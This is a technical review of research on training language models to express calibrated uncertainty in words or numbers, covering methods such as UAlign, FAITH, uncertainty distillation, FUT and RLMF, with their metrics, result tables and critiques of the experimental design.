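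Suppose a system has calibrated scores for three answers about company launch dates. The human data suggest "almost certain" for 0.95, "better than even" for 0.6 and "unlikely" for 0.2. These phrases are far enough apart that readers would rarely rank them in the wrong order, but each can still mislead.

For the first answer, "It is almost certain that the company launched in 1998" has a median reading of 95%. A reader one standard deviation lower would take it as 84% and expect about one error in six, when the real rate is one in twenty. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, written for the European Food Safety Authority, reports that people tend to underestimate high probabilities in this way and overestimate low ones. The harm here is small because the worst likely result is an unnecessary check.

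For the second, "likely" sounds more natural than "better than even" but is too strong. On the same bell-curve assumption, about a third of readers would take "likely" to mean more than 75%, compared with 5% for "better than even". With a cut-off of 75%, those readers would use an answer they should have checked. "I think it launched in 1998" also sounds more natural, and its average reading is 63%, although the lookup table doesn't show how much readings vary.

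The third answer is the hardest to word. "Unlikely" fits the score, but "It is unlikely that the company launched in 1998" sounds as if the model had evidence against 1998, when that year is its best guess. "I'm not sure, but it may be 1998" is more natural, but the lookup table lists its average as 53%, more than twice the score. A better reply would be "I don't know. My best guess is 1998, but that is probably wrong." The survey's median for "probably not" is 25%, which is close to the score, and the reply still gives the user a year to look up.

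Each phrase has to cover every score in its state. If the middle state runs from 0.4 to 0.75 and most of its answers score near the top, their average accuracy could be 70%, and "likely" would fit better than "better than even". The designer should use graded questions to measure how accurate the answers in each state are before choosing its phrase, and measure again whenever a cut-off changes.

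## Putting the state in the prompt and training the model to use it

A system can also give the knowledge state to the model by adding it to the prompt before the model answers. But small models often interpret phrases about probability in odd ways, so researchers train them to use the added text. UAlign adds two numbers to the question, and FAITH, a later system, replaces the numbers with a phrase. Both systems train and test Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on short factual questions.

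### UAlign: two numbers after the question

Xue and colleagues built UAlign in five steps.

1. They took all 11,679 training questions from SciQ and half of those from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and sampled ten answers to each at a temperature of 0.2. They computed sampled accuracy and semantic entropy from these answers. If all ten answers were wrong, they replaced the reference answer with "Sorry, I don't know."
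2. They fine-tuned two versions of the model to predict the two scores from the question alone. Each version adds a small set of new parameters to the original model, less than 1% of its size.
3. They trained a reward model to judge whether a sampled answer was right. It reads the question, the answer and both scores.
4. They trained the policy model, which is the model that will answer users. It received each question with the two predicted scores and wrote an answer. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update, made the answer more probable if the reward model judged it right. A penalty kept the policy model close to the original.
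5. For a new question, the predictors supply the two scores and the policy model answers. This needs neither a reference answer nor repeated sampling. With Llama, answering the TriviaQA test questions took 66 minutes instead of 58.

The paper does not make clear how the policy model learns to refuse. Its algorithm fine-tunes the predictors and the reward model and then runs PPO, with no separate step to train the policy model on the refusals.

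Adding both scores made the reward model more accurate, by 2.5 to 9.9 percentage points across four datasets and two models. In the training data, a sampled accuracy of 0 means that every sampled answer to the question is wrong, and 1 means that every one is right, so the reward model can copy the score for those questions. It has to tell good answers from bad ones only when the score is in between.

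### What precision and truthfulness measure

Both papers use the same two measures. They count a test question as known if at least one of the sampled answers is right, and then sort the trained model's replies into six groups:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Known question** | KC | KI | KR |
| **Unknown question** | UC | UI | UR |

precision = KC / (KC + KI + KR)

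truthfulness = (KC + UR) / (all six groups)

Suppose 70 of 100 questions are known. The model answers 56 of them correctly and 9 wrongly, and refuses 5. It refuses 6 of the 30 unknown questions and answers 24 wrongly. Its precision is 56/70, or 80%, and its truthfulness is (56 + 6)/100, or 62%.

"Precision" is misleading here because it usually means the share of a model's answers that are right, which in this example is 56 out of 89, or 63%. The papers' version leaves out unknown questions, so a model could invent an answer to every one of them without lowering its precision. Truthfulness includes those questions, but a correct answer to one earns no credit because Xue and colleagues exclude such answers as lucky guesses.

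The table gives precision followed by truthfulness, in percent, for UAlign and three alternatives. The "familiar" columns are averages over the three datasets used in training. (A few of the averages printed in the two papers don't match the separate results behind them, so the averages here come from the separate results.)

| Method | Llama, familiar | Llama, LSQA | Mistral, familiar | Mistral, LSQA |
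|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two worked examples in the prompt, no training | 65.6 / 40.3 | 77.4 / 53.0 | 66.2 / 38.4 | 74.1 / 47.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on reference answers | 61.5 / 38.2 | 68.1 / 46.6 | 63.7 / 37.2 | 68.3 / 44.0 |
| PPO without the scores | 68.7 / 41.7 | 72.2 / 48.4 | 68.1 / 39.5 | 74.5 / 49.7 |
| UAlign | 70.7 / 43.7 | 79.6 / 55.9 | 69.8 / 41.8 | 76.3 / 52.9 |

Xue and colleagues describe the method in the third row as UAlign without the scores, so comparing it with UAlign shows what the scores contribute. On familiar datasets, they add about two points to each measure. On LSQA, they add more than seven points to both measures for Llama, but only 1.8 points of precision and 3.2 of truthfulness for Mistral. Much of Llama's gain on LSQA makes up for what it lost in training, since PPO without the scores did worse there than two examples in the prompt. Mistral also had a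 higher precision on LSQA (79.2%) without training, when prompted to recall relevant facts before answering.

### FAITH: a phrase in place of the numbers

FAITH uses the same three training datasets. Dong and colleagues sample six answers per question and describe this as UAlign's setting, although Xue and colleagues report ten. Their rule then converts the two scores into one of the four states. The rest of the method has five steps.

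1. They fine-tune the model on prompts that contain the question and its state. The state goes on a line headed "Self-Eval", and the desired reply follows.
2. They fine-tune a separate state estimator, which reads the question and predicts one of the four states.
3. They train a reward model to predict a score for each answer from the question, the answer and the state.
4. They train the policy model with PPO, starting from the fine-tuned model and using the reward model's scores.
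5. For a new question, the estimator predicts the state and the policy model reads it and answers. A further model can then correct the answer using passages from Wikipedia, but the results below exclude that step.

On familiar datasets, this gave Llama an average precision of 73.7% and a truthfulness of 45.3%, and gave Mistral 72.4% and 45.2%. All four figures are 1.6 to 3.4 points higher than UAlign's. On WebQuestions, which neither system used in training, precision was 0.4 points higher than UAlign's for Llama and 1.0 point lower for Mistral.

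FAITH may differ most from UAlign in the replies it trains the model to give. UAlign replaces the reference answer to an unknown question with a refusal. In FAITH's description and prompt templates, the desired reply is the reference answer for every question, whatever the state. Suppose the model gave six different wrong answers to a TriviaQA question about which Bond film had a title song by Rita Coolidge. Its training prompt would contain "Not have knowledge and not honesty", and the desired reply would still be the correct answer, "Octopussy". The state would then be a label for hard questions, and training would give the model no example of declining to answer one.

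The results fit this reading. If a model never correctly refuses an unknown question, its truthfulness equals its precision times the share of questions that are known. For Mistral on TriviaQA, truthfulness divided by precision is 0.696 both after supervised fine-tuning and after PPO, as we would expect if 69.6% of the questions were known and the model correctly refused none of the others. In that case, truthfulness rises only because the model answers more known questions correctly, and it adds no information about whether the model recognises when it doesn't know an answer.

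### Words against numbers

To test the phrases separately from the reward, Dong and colleagues compared two versions trained only with supervised fine-tuning, one with UAlign's two numbers in the prompt and the other with FAITH's phrase. The table gives precision followed by truthfulness, in percent.

| | Numbers | Words | Change with words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, familiar | 70.22 / 43.27 | 72.27 / 44.54 | +2.05 / +1.27 |
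| Llama, WebQuestions | 66.12 / 32.58 | 66.94 / 33.10 | +0.82 / +0.52 |
| Mistral, familiar | 65.61 / 41.30 | 71.85 / 44.83 | +6.24 / +3.53 |
| Mistral, WebQuestions | 55.34 / 36.87 | 51.99 / 41.77 | −3.35 / +4.90 |

Words do better than numbers in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception is Mistral's precision on WebQuestions. That test set has only 1,348 questions, and the two precision figures each have a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance could explain some of the gap. Oddly, truthfulness rose in the same row while precision fell. Truthfulness divided by precision is 0.67 with numbers and 0.80 with words. Either the model with words correctly refused at least 5% more of the questions, or the two versions had different sets of known questions, in which case their precision figures aren't comparable.

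Dong and colleagues attribute the overall gain to the meaning of the words, but their test also changed several other things. With only four categories, the model trains on far more examples of each. Sampled accuracy from six answers can take seven values, and pairing it with entropy gives further combinations, many of them rare in the training data.

The two versions of the prompt also use different predictors. For a new question, one model writes out two scores for the version with numbers, and another picks one of four states for the version with words. If the state is easier to predict than the scores, the version with words will be wrong less often.

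Differences in the desired replies are another possible cause. If the version with numbers kept UAlign's refusals while the version with words had reference answers, the comparison would partly be between two kinds of training data. But the paper says all other settings were unchanged, and Mistral's results support this. Its truthfulness divided by precision is nearly identical for the two versions on TriviaQA (0.697 and 0.696) and Natural Questions (0.497 for both). Training on thousands of refusals should have raised this ratio by teaching the model to refuse some unknown questions correctly. Different replies are therefore probably not the main explanation, although the paper doesn't state which ones the version with numbers used.

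There is also reason to expect any label to help, whatever its wording. Supervised fine-tuning without scores lowered the models' precision, and Xue and colleagues warn that training a model on facts it doesn't know encourages it to make things up. If a label marks the hard questions, the model could learn to guess only when it sees that label, and its behaviour on known questions would suffer less. For Llama, adding the numbers raised precision from 61.5% to 70.2%, and switching to words added only two more points. For Mistral, the words helped more, adding 6.2 points after the numbers had added 1.9. The figures for plain fine-tuning are identical in the two papers, so they probably come from the earlier study, which used different training settings.

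A better experiment would train five versions of the same model:

| Text added to each question | What the version would show |
|---|---|
| The two raw scores | The starting point |
| One fixed pair of numbers for each of the four states | A gain over the raw scores would come from having only four categories |
| An arbitrary label for each state, such as "maple" or "blue" | A gain over the fixed pairs would mean that numbers are hard to use even when there are only four |
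| FAITH's phrases | A gain over the arbitrary labels would come from the meaning of the words |
| FAITH's phrases, each attached to the wrong state | A loss compared with the arbitrary labels would mean that the model relies on what the words normally mean |

All five versions would need the same training questions and desired replies. In the last four, a single estimator should predict the state and ordinary software should insert the text, so that all four get the same predictions. The raw scores could come from UAlign's predictors, but a fairer test would also try the scores computed from samples, to separate out the effect of prediction errors. Each version should be trained several times with different random seeds, because some of the relevant differences are only a point or two.

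Repeating the experiment with less data would also help. With tens of thousands of examples, a model can probably learn what "maple" stands for. If the ordinary meaning of a phrase is useful, it should help most when the model has seen only a few hundred examples.

### What the reward can teach

To discourage guessing, Dong and colleagues add a second term for the state to the reward for a right answer:

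reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) + (value of the question's state)

The state's value is 2, 1, −1 or −2. This gives the following rewards:

| State | Right answer | Wrong answer | Sampled answers in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have knowledge and honesty | 3 | 2 | All right |
| Have knowledge but not honesty | 2 | 1 | Some right, some wrong |
| Not have knowledge but honesty | 0 | −1 | All wrong |
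| Not have knowledge and not honesty | −1 | −2 | All wrong |

In every row, a right answer earns exactly one point more than a wrong one. The second term depends on the question's state, which is fixed before the policy model writes anything, so it can't favour one answer to a question over another. In symbols, for a question x in state s:

expected reward = P(right answer | x, s) + value(s)

Training can change only the first term. The added constant may make individual updates noisier, but PPO normally subtracts an estimate of the expected reward. That estimate can easily account for the state because the state is in the prompt.

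Refusals don't match the reference answer, so the formula gives them the same reward as wrong answers. A guess therefore never scores worse than "I don't know". The second term was supposed to correct this incentive to guess, but to do so, the reward would have to depend on the state and the reply together. For example, a refusal could earn half a point when the state indicates that the model lacks the knowledge and nothing when it indicates that the model has it.

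The policy model is trained on a reward model's prediction of the formula's reward, which could make matters worse. If the grading and grouping are accurate, three of the four states contain only right answers or only wrong ones, as the last column of the table shows. The reward model can predict the reward for those states from the label alone. Its training data contains no right answers to unknown questions, so it may well give −2 to any answer to such a question, including a correct one. The useful feedback would then come mostly from questions that the policy model sometimes gets right.

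(The published version of the paper adds the reference answer to the reward model's inputs, which would make right answers easier to recognise. But its formula for policy training leaves the reference answer out, and the earlier preprint doesn't include it in either place.)

The measured gains from PPO don't show a consistent advantage for the new reward. For Llama on familiar datasets, average precision rose by 1.5 points with FAITH's reward and 0.5 with UAlign's, which depends only on whether the answer is right. The paper cites the Llama results as evidence for its design. But for Mistral, precision rose by 0.6 points with FAITH's reward and 4.2 with UAlign's. Neither comparison isolates the reward, because the two systems use different prompts, and Mistral started from a much lower precision with UAlign's numbers, which left more room to improve. A fair test would run PPO twice from the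 same fine-tuned FAITH model, once with the reward's second term and once without it. If the formula accurately describes the training, the two results should be about the same.

### Predicting the state for a new question

Both systems predict their scores or states because sampling several answers to every user's question is slow. On TriviaQA, Xue and colleagues' predictions of sampled accuracy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.80 for Llama and 0.82 for Mistral, so a question alone gives a fair indication of whether the model will answer it correctly.

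Dong and colleagues compared FAITH's estimator with states computed from six fresh samples per test question. With sampled states, Llama's precision on familiar datasets was 75.1% instead of 73.7%, and its truthfulness was 46.1% instead of 45.3%. Mistral's averages changed by less than 0.1 points. They present this as a trade-off in which sampling takes more computation but works slightly better.

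But that option can't be used in practice, because the paper computes the sampled states with the same rule as for the training data, and that rule needs reference answers. As the paper describes it, the prompt for each test question therefore contained information derived from that question's answer. The state "Not have knowledge but honesty", for instance, would indicate that the answer the model always gives is wrong.

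The sampled version is better seen as an upper limit on what a perfect estimator could achieve. The estimator comes close to that limit. This may be because it usually predicts the right state, or because the policy model hardly uses the state and so is little affected by mistakes. Dong and colleagues measure the estimator only by its effect on the final answers, so their results don't show which explanation is right. Giving the policy model randomly shuffled states would test this. If precision barely fell, the state would be contributing little when the model is in use, though it might still have helped during training.

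The number of samples used to build the training data seems to matter more, because Llama's average truthfulness rose by about three points when Dong and colleagues used twelve instead of six. But more samples also make more questions count as known. The results for SciQ, which has 1,000 test questions, suggest that this explains most of the gain there:

| Samples per question | Precision | Truthfulness | Known questions implied |
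|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 80.29% | 49.70% | 619 |
| 8 | 81.52% | 54.70% | 671 |
| 10 | 80.94% | 55.20% | 682 |
| 12 | 80.76% | 55.40% | 686 |

The last column is truthfulness divided by precision, assuming the model made no correct refusals. Under that assumption, every row fits a whole number of known questions to two decimal places. Precision hardly changed between six and twelve samples. If it had stayed at exactly 80.29% while the number of known questions rose to 686, truthfulness would have been 55.1%, so the wider definition of "known" accounts for about 5.4 of the 5.7 points gained. TriviaQA and WebQuestions show a similar pattern, but on Natural Questions truthfulness stayed at about 26% while precision rose by 2.4 points.

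### States that go out of date

Both systems compute their scores from the original model's answers and then train the model, which changes its answers. Once either system is in use, the state in the prompt may describe what the model knew before training.

FAITH is particularly exposed to this problem. Its supervised stage goes through the training questions three times, training the model to give the reference answers. The model may learn some answers it originally lacked, but PPO then presents the same questions with the old states. A prompt could include "Not have knowledge and not honesty" for a question that the model now answers correctly every time.

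Xue and colleagues considered the problem and decided not to update their predictors. They argue that the penalty in PPO keeps the model's knowledge close to where it started, and they support this by measuring Llama's sampled accuracy on 9,960 TriviaQA questions before and after training:

| Sampled accuracy | Questions before training | Questions after training |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 2,404 | 2,116 |
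| 0.25 to below 0.5 | 1,786 | 1,628 |
| 0.5 to below 0.75 | 1,509 | 1,747 |
| 0.75 and above | 4,261 | 4,469 |

The two lower ranges lost 446 questions in total, so at least that many, or 4.5%, must have moved from one range to another. The real number could be much higher, because the totals don't show how many individual questions moved. If 500 questions moved up from the lowest range and 500 others took their place, the totals would be unchanged, but the predictors would be wrong about all 1,000.

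Both measures have this problem if researchers sample the original model to decide which test questions it knows. If training then teaches the model the right answer to a question it used to get wrong, that question still counts as unknown. The model gets no credit for answering it correctly, and a refusal would raise truthfulness.

One remedy is to sample the trained model again, recompute the states and retrain the estimator. This would take fairly little computing time for short answers. Xue and colleagues took 25 minutes to sample ten answers to each of 10,000 questions from Llama-3-8B on four A100 graphics processors, so 100,000 questions would take about four hours. But the trained model expects a state in its prompt, and the state may influence its answers. The researchers could leave that line blank while sampling, but unless the model had seen some prompts without a state during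 training, the blank line itself could change its answers.

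## Training the model to state its own knowledge

A separate estimator has to supply the knowledge state when it is part of the prompt. Researchers can instead train the model to write its own knowledge state along with its answer. Without such training, a model's hedges carry little information about whether its answers are right. The models in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, and their level of hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56.

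Mielke and colleagues' chatbot used a separate calibrator to choose its level of confidence. Most later methods train a single model to both choose the level and write the answer, using examples that pair each answer with a suitable confidence phrase. These methods differ mainly in how they choose the phrase for each example.

### Six openings for a reply

The clearest early design is the 2023 method of Yang and colleagues, which counts a question as known if at least one of ten answers sampled at temperature 1 is right. For an unknown question, the desired reply is "I apologize, but I'm not able to provide an answer". For a known one, it is one of the model's own correct answers after one of five openings, which run from least to most certain:

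- "I'm really not sure about this, but"
- "I'm not completely sure about this, but"
- "I don't have strong feelings either way, but"
- "I'm fairly confident that"
- "I'm absolutely certain that"

The sampled accuracy determines which of the five openings an answer gets, although the paper doesn't list the accuracy range for each. The middle opening is a strange choice for a factual question because it sounds more like indifference than doubt. The numerical version replaces the openings with a percentage.

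Three scores compare the trained model with the original:

prudence = share refused, among questions that neither model answers correctly

over-conservativeness = share refused, among questions that the original model answers correctly

honesty = ½ × (prudence + 1 − over-conservativeness)

Suppose the original model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. The trained model refuses 7 of those 70, refuses 15 of the other 30 and gets the remaining 15 wrong. Its prudence is 50%, its over-conservativeness is 10% and its honesty is 70%. A model that refuses every question has an honesty of 50%, as does one that refuses none.

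Because the honesty score averages two rates, how much each refusal changes it depends on the original model's accuracy. In this example, replacing one wrong answer with a refusal raises the score as much as losing 2.3 right answers lowers it, a trade-off that may or may not suit the user.

The scores also don't depend on which of the five openings an answer uses. The researchers detect refusals by searching for strings such as "I apologize", so an answer that begins "I'm really not sure about this, but" counts as a plain answer. They say that calibrating the expressed confidence is outside the scope of their work. Their results therefore don't show whether answers that begin "I'm fairly confident" are right more often than answers that begin "I'm not completely sure".

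The table gives results for Llama-2-13B-chat on 9,960 TriviaQA questions, in percent.

| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 | 50.00 | 73.71 |
| No training, but a prompt that permits refusal | 33.77 | 12.50 | 60.64 | 64.70 |
| Trained on plain answers and refusals | 47.70 | 9.94 | 68.88 | 71.30 |
| Trained with verbal confidence | 58.91 | 10.68 | 74.12 | 73.34 |
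| Trained with numerical confidence | 61.11 | 12.38 | 74.37 | 69.80 |
| Trained on all ten samples, with wrong answers replaced by refusals | 67.72 | 15.89 | 75.91 | 68.88 |

Expressing uncertainty in words is nearly tied with expressing it in numbers on honesty, but the model keeps 3.5 points more accuracy with words. The test has enough questions that their selection is unlikely to explain the gap, though a second training run might change it.

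Adding a statement of confidence also made the model better at refusing. The third and fourth rows use the same rule for deciding which questions are known, but prudence is 11 points higher with the verbal openings. This may be because plain training gives the same kind of target to a question the model gets right once in ten attempts and one it always gets right, while the openings distinguish them.

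The verbal version has almost the same accuracy as the original model, but it gets a different set of questions right. It refuses 10.68% of the questions that the original model got right, which is 7.9% of the whole test. To reach 73.34% accuracy, it must have gained about 7.5 points on questions that the original model got wrong, or less if some of its refusals also contained the right answer.

### How far the refusals transfer

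Which version did better varied across the new datasets. On Non-AmbigQA, a set of unambiguous search queries, the verbal version had higher honesty (68.74% against 67.54%) and accuracy (49.54% against 47.02%). It also refused fewer of 1,000 easy questions that the original model had written and answered correctly (3.6% against 5.1%). The numerical version did better on 1,000 questions asking who wrote scientific papers from 2023, whose answers the model could not have known. It refused 87.3% of them, while the verbal version refused 79.9%. Those questions all have the same form, so the gap may show how the two versions handle one type of question more than how well they recognise what they don't know in general.

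The models did much worse on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, the verbal version's prudence was only 2.6%, and adding 284 MMLU questions to the training data raised it to 14.6%. Adding the same questions raised the prudence of the model trained on all ten samples from 9.5% to 79.0%, but that model then refused 44.6% of the questions the original model had answered correctly, and its accuracy fell from 49.9% to 33.7%. Evidently, a few hundred examples can teach a model to refuse a familiar type of question without teaching it which ones to refuse.

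Prudence did not consistently improve with model size. With verbal confidence, Llama 2's prudence on TriviaQA was 56.0% at 7 billion parameters, 58.9% at 13 billion and 51.4% at 70 billion. The largest model did, however, have the fewest mistaken refusals. The effect on accuracy varied between model families, with Baichuan2-7B losing 7.6 points and Qwen-7B gaining 5.2.

### Uncertainty distillation

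Yang and colleagues attach a phrase to each question. In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) instead attach a phrase to each answer, and they use reference answers to check what the phrases should mean. Their method has five steps.

1. Take questions that were not in the model's training data, sample 100 answers to each, and count how often each distinct answer appears.
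2. Use the reference answers to estimate how often answers with a given frequency are right. The researchers do this with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the frequency rises.
3. Divide the estimated probabilities into five equal ranges, from "very low confidence" (0 to 0.2) to "very high confidence" (0.8 to 1).
4. Add the phrase to the end of each answer and fine-tune the model on the results. The training data includes right answers and, in the main experiments, at most one wrong answer per question.
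5. For a new question, the model writes one answer and its phrase, with no further sampling.

Suppose an answer appears in 90 of the 100 samples, and answers this frequent are right 70% of the time. The desired reply gives that answer with "high confidence", based on the 70% accuracy. The raw frequency of 90% would have put it in the top range.

Hager and colleagues tested two models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and SocialIQA, a dataset about social situations. They compared their method with prompting the untrained model for its confidence and with semantic clustering, which groups 20 sampled answers by meaning.

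| Model and dataset | AUROC, distillation | AUROC, prompt | AUROC, clustering | Accuracy, distillation | Accuracy, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B, MMLU | 0.693 | 0.587 | 0.667 | 60.1% | 63.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.743 | 0.548 | 0.646 | 53.2% | 61.3% |
| Ministral-8B, SocialIQA | 0.632 | 0.539 | 0.603 | 71.2% | 72.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SocialIQA | 0.784 | 0.545 | 0.601 | 65.3% | 68.5% |

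Distillation had the highest AUROC in all four cases, using a single answer per question. Answers in the top two states were right 76 to 83% of the time. However, accuracy was 0.9 to 8.1 points lower than with the prompt. The paper describes this loss as small, but eight points would matter to most users.

Recalibration greatly improved Llama's AUROC on SocialIQA, which was only 0.680 without it. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores, so the gain must come from how it distributes them among the five phrases. If a model usually repeats its answers, right or wrong, most raw frequencies fall in the top range, so most answers get the same phrase and the model has little contrast to learn from. Recalibration made no difference for a smaller model whose frequencies already matched its accuracy.

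A model needs training examples of low confidence, but fine-tuning on a wrong answer also makes that answer more probable. In a test with Instruct-T5, a small model that Hager and colleagues trained themselves, allowing up to three wrong answers per question in the training data raised AUROC from 0.723 to 0.757 but cut accuracy from 52.9% to 44.7%. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) train the model on only the part of a wrong reply that states its confidence, leaving out the reasoning and the answer, so that it learns to express doubt after a mistake without learning to make the mistake.

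Hager and colleagues did not test whether the phrases stay calibrated on unfamiliar subjects, and none of their models had more than 8 billion parameters.

### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning

Both of these methods need reference answers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* introduces Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), which needs only questions and the model's own answers. It measures the confidence of a sampled answer as the share of the other samples that don't contradict it, and chooses a phrase from this table:

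| Confidence | Phrase |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | Impossible |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | Almost impossible |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | Unlikely |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | Somewhat doubtful |
| 0.4 to 0.55 | Possible |
| 0.55 to 0.7 | Likely |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | Quite likely |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | Very likely |
| 0.9 to 1 | Certain |

If a model says five times that a company launched in 1998 and once that it launched in 1999, each 1998 answer has a confidence of 0.8, because four of the five other samples agree with it. No other sample agrees with the 1999 answer, so its confidence is 0. The six training replies are therefore five versions of "It is quite likely that the company launched in 1998" and one "It is impossible that the company launched in 1999".

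Training on every sample, including any whose answer differs from the rest, is meant to add hedges without changing how often the model gives each answer. In one version of FUT, a second language model works the hedge into the answer's wording. Another version uses less compute and adds a short sentence such as "It is quite likely" after the answer.

The researchers sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions from PopQA, which asks about often obscure people and works, and fine-tuned three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is expected if a model's wording is unrelated to its internal confidence. The original models scored 0.52 or 0.53, and a prompt asking for hedges raised this only to between 0.55 and 0.59. FUT reached 0.71 to 0.79 with the phrase inside the sentence and 0.59 to 0.73 with the phrase at the end.

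The effect carried over to other short factual questions. OLMo2-13B scored 0.78 on PopQA, 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.77 on TriviaQA, although it was trained only on PopQA. Its accuracy fell by 1.7, 3.3 and 0.4 points respectively. A version that predicted a number instead of writing a phrase scored 0.81, 0.78 and 0.78, so using phrases reduced faithfulness only slightly.

Users may misunderstand the phrases. On PopQA, the model that puts phrases inside the sentence used "impossible" in 33.9% of its replies and "almost impossible" in another 20.3%. "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed *Two of Us*" reads as a denial, as does "unlikely" in front of a best guess. The researchers used GPT-5 to compare answers and warned it not to read "It is impossible" as a negation, but ordinary users get no such warning.

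A second set of phrases, from "highly improbable" to "definite", did equally well, with a faithfulness of 0.80. But the researchers changed the examples in the grading prompt to match the new phrases. The result shows that a model can learn different vocabularies, but not which one people would understand better.

FUT also hedges too much on some questions. Of 932 test replies, 94 were less faithful than the original model's. The original model nearly always sounds certain, and no wording can overstate confidence more than sounding certain does. So if the answer and the internal confidence stayed the same, these 94 replies must have understated that confidence. "Very likely" appears in 26.6% of them but in only 7.5% of all replies, which is consistent with the model using it for answers it always gives.

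Putting the phrase first might also keep the model from giving its best guess. Suppose four of ten samples name one director and the other six each name a different person. The four matching replies begin "It is somewhat doubtful" and the others begin "It is impossible". At temperature zero, the model could pick "impossible" because that opening is more common, and then have to complete the sentence with one of the rarer names. Accuracy was about the same with the phrase at the end, so this probably doesn't happen often enough to matter much.

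### Rewarding the right level of confidence

Supervised fine-tuning treats the phrases as separate pieces of text. If the desired phrase is "certain", nothing in the training objective makes "very likely" a smaller mistake than "impossible". Reinforcement learning can take account of the distance. In one current method, called RLCR, the model writes an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1, and earns

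reward = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p² − (c − p)²

This is highest when c equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. FAITH's reward lacked this property because its second term depended only on the question.

In practice, models often don't reach this optimum. Wang and colleagues examined three models with up to 8 billion parameters and found that fewer than 5% of their replies stated a confidence below 0.5 before training. This matters because reinforcement learning can only reward what the model tries. For each possible value of c,

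size of the update = probability of writing c × (expected reward for c − average reward)

If a model almost never writes 0.3, training therefore rarely rewards it for doing so, even when 0.3 is correct. RLCR brought Qwen3-8B's average confidence closer to its accuracy but did not improve AUROC. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also found that stated confidence collapsed to a few values, shared by right and wrong answers. It proposes reading confidence from the model's output probabilities instead of sampling a number.

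Wang and colleagues keep the written number and add a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 replies to each question and set the target confidence for each reply to

½ × (share of the 50 replies that are right) + ½ × (1 if this reply is right, otherwise 0)

If 40 of the 50 are right, the right replies get a target of 0.9 and the wrong ones 0.4. The average is still 0.8, so the targets match the model's accuracy on the question while separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers then select equal numbers of examples at each level so that the model practices using the whole scale. Across 16 mathematical and general reasoning benchmarks, this improved calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement learning methods, with comparable accuracy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trains the two skills separately and also reports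 better calibration without loss of accuracy, on models of 8 and 14 billion parameters.

### Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback

While RLCR rewards confidence that matches correctness, the method in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) mainly rewards confidence that matches the model's own consistency. This method, RLMF, has five steps.

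1. The model writes 32 replies to a question and gives each sentence a confidence from 0 to 1.
2. A second model checks each sentence against the sampled replies. The share that are consistent with it is the internal confidence.
3. Each reply earns a reward for stating a confidence close to the internal one, with further terms for accuracy, calibration and correct formatting.
4. The model judges how well its stated confidence matches its internal confidence. If a reply is more faithful than average, an accurate judgment increases the weight of that reply in training.
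5. After training, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, replaces the numbers with hedges.

Step 4 is the metacognitive part, meaning that it concerns the model's assessment of its own performance. Let F be the share of sentences whose stated confidence is within 0.1 of the internal confidence, and let G be the model's own estimate of how faithful it was. The faithfulness part of the training signal is multiplied by

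1 + (1 − (G − F)²)

For a perfectly faithful reply (F = 1), the multiplier is 1.99 if the model's estimate is 0.9 and 1.36 if the estimate is 0.2. Some of the benefit could come simply from giving faithfulness more weight, since the multiplier is never below 1.

The table gives average faithfulness and accuracy over ten datasets, including some in mathematics and science. The faithfulness scale is a revised version of the one used for FUT.

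| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, faithfulness | Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy | Qwen3-8B, faithfulness | Qwen3-8B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| FUT | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Same rewards, without step 4 | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| RLMF, numbers | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| RLMF, rewritten in words | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

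RLMF is the most faithful method for both models, and rewriting the numbers in words reduces faithfulness very little. Prompted frontier models scored lower, with GPT-5 at 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.70. The paper's headline claim, that metacognitive feedback improves results by up to 63%, comes from Qwen, which became slightly less faithful under ordinary reinforcement learning. The gain for Llama was 9%.

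The results for FUT are less encouraging than those in its own paper. Qwen's accuracy fell by 17 points, and faithfulness across the ten datasets was well below the 0.76 to 0.78 that OLMo2-13B achieved on short factual questions.

Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence of transfer, because the reinforcement learning used only 2,000 PopQA questions. But the models had already been through supervised fine-tuning on 1,800 examples from all ten test datasets, and those examples included the measured internal confidence for each sentence. The RLMF models had therefore been trained on the right kind of confidence statement for every subject in the test, while the FUT models had been trained only on PopQA. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is fairer, because those models had the same supervised fine-tuning.

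Wording the hedges in a separate rewriting step lets an operator change the vocabulary or tone without retraining. Human judges also preferred the rewritten hedges to FUT's in at least 95% of comparisons for naturalness, variety, helpfulness and suitability. However, the extra step requires a second model call for each reply.

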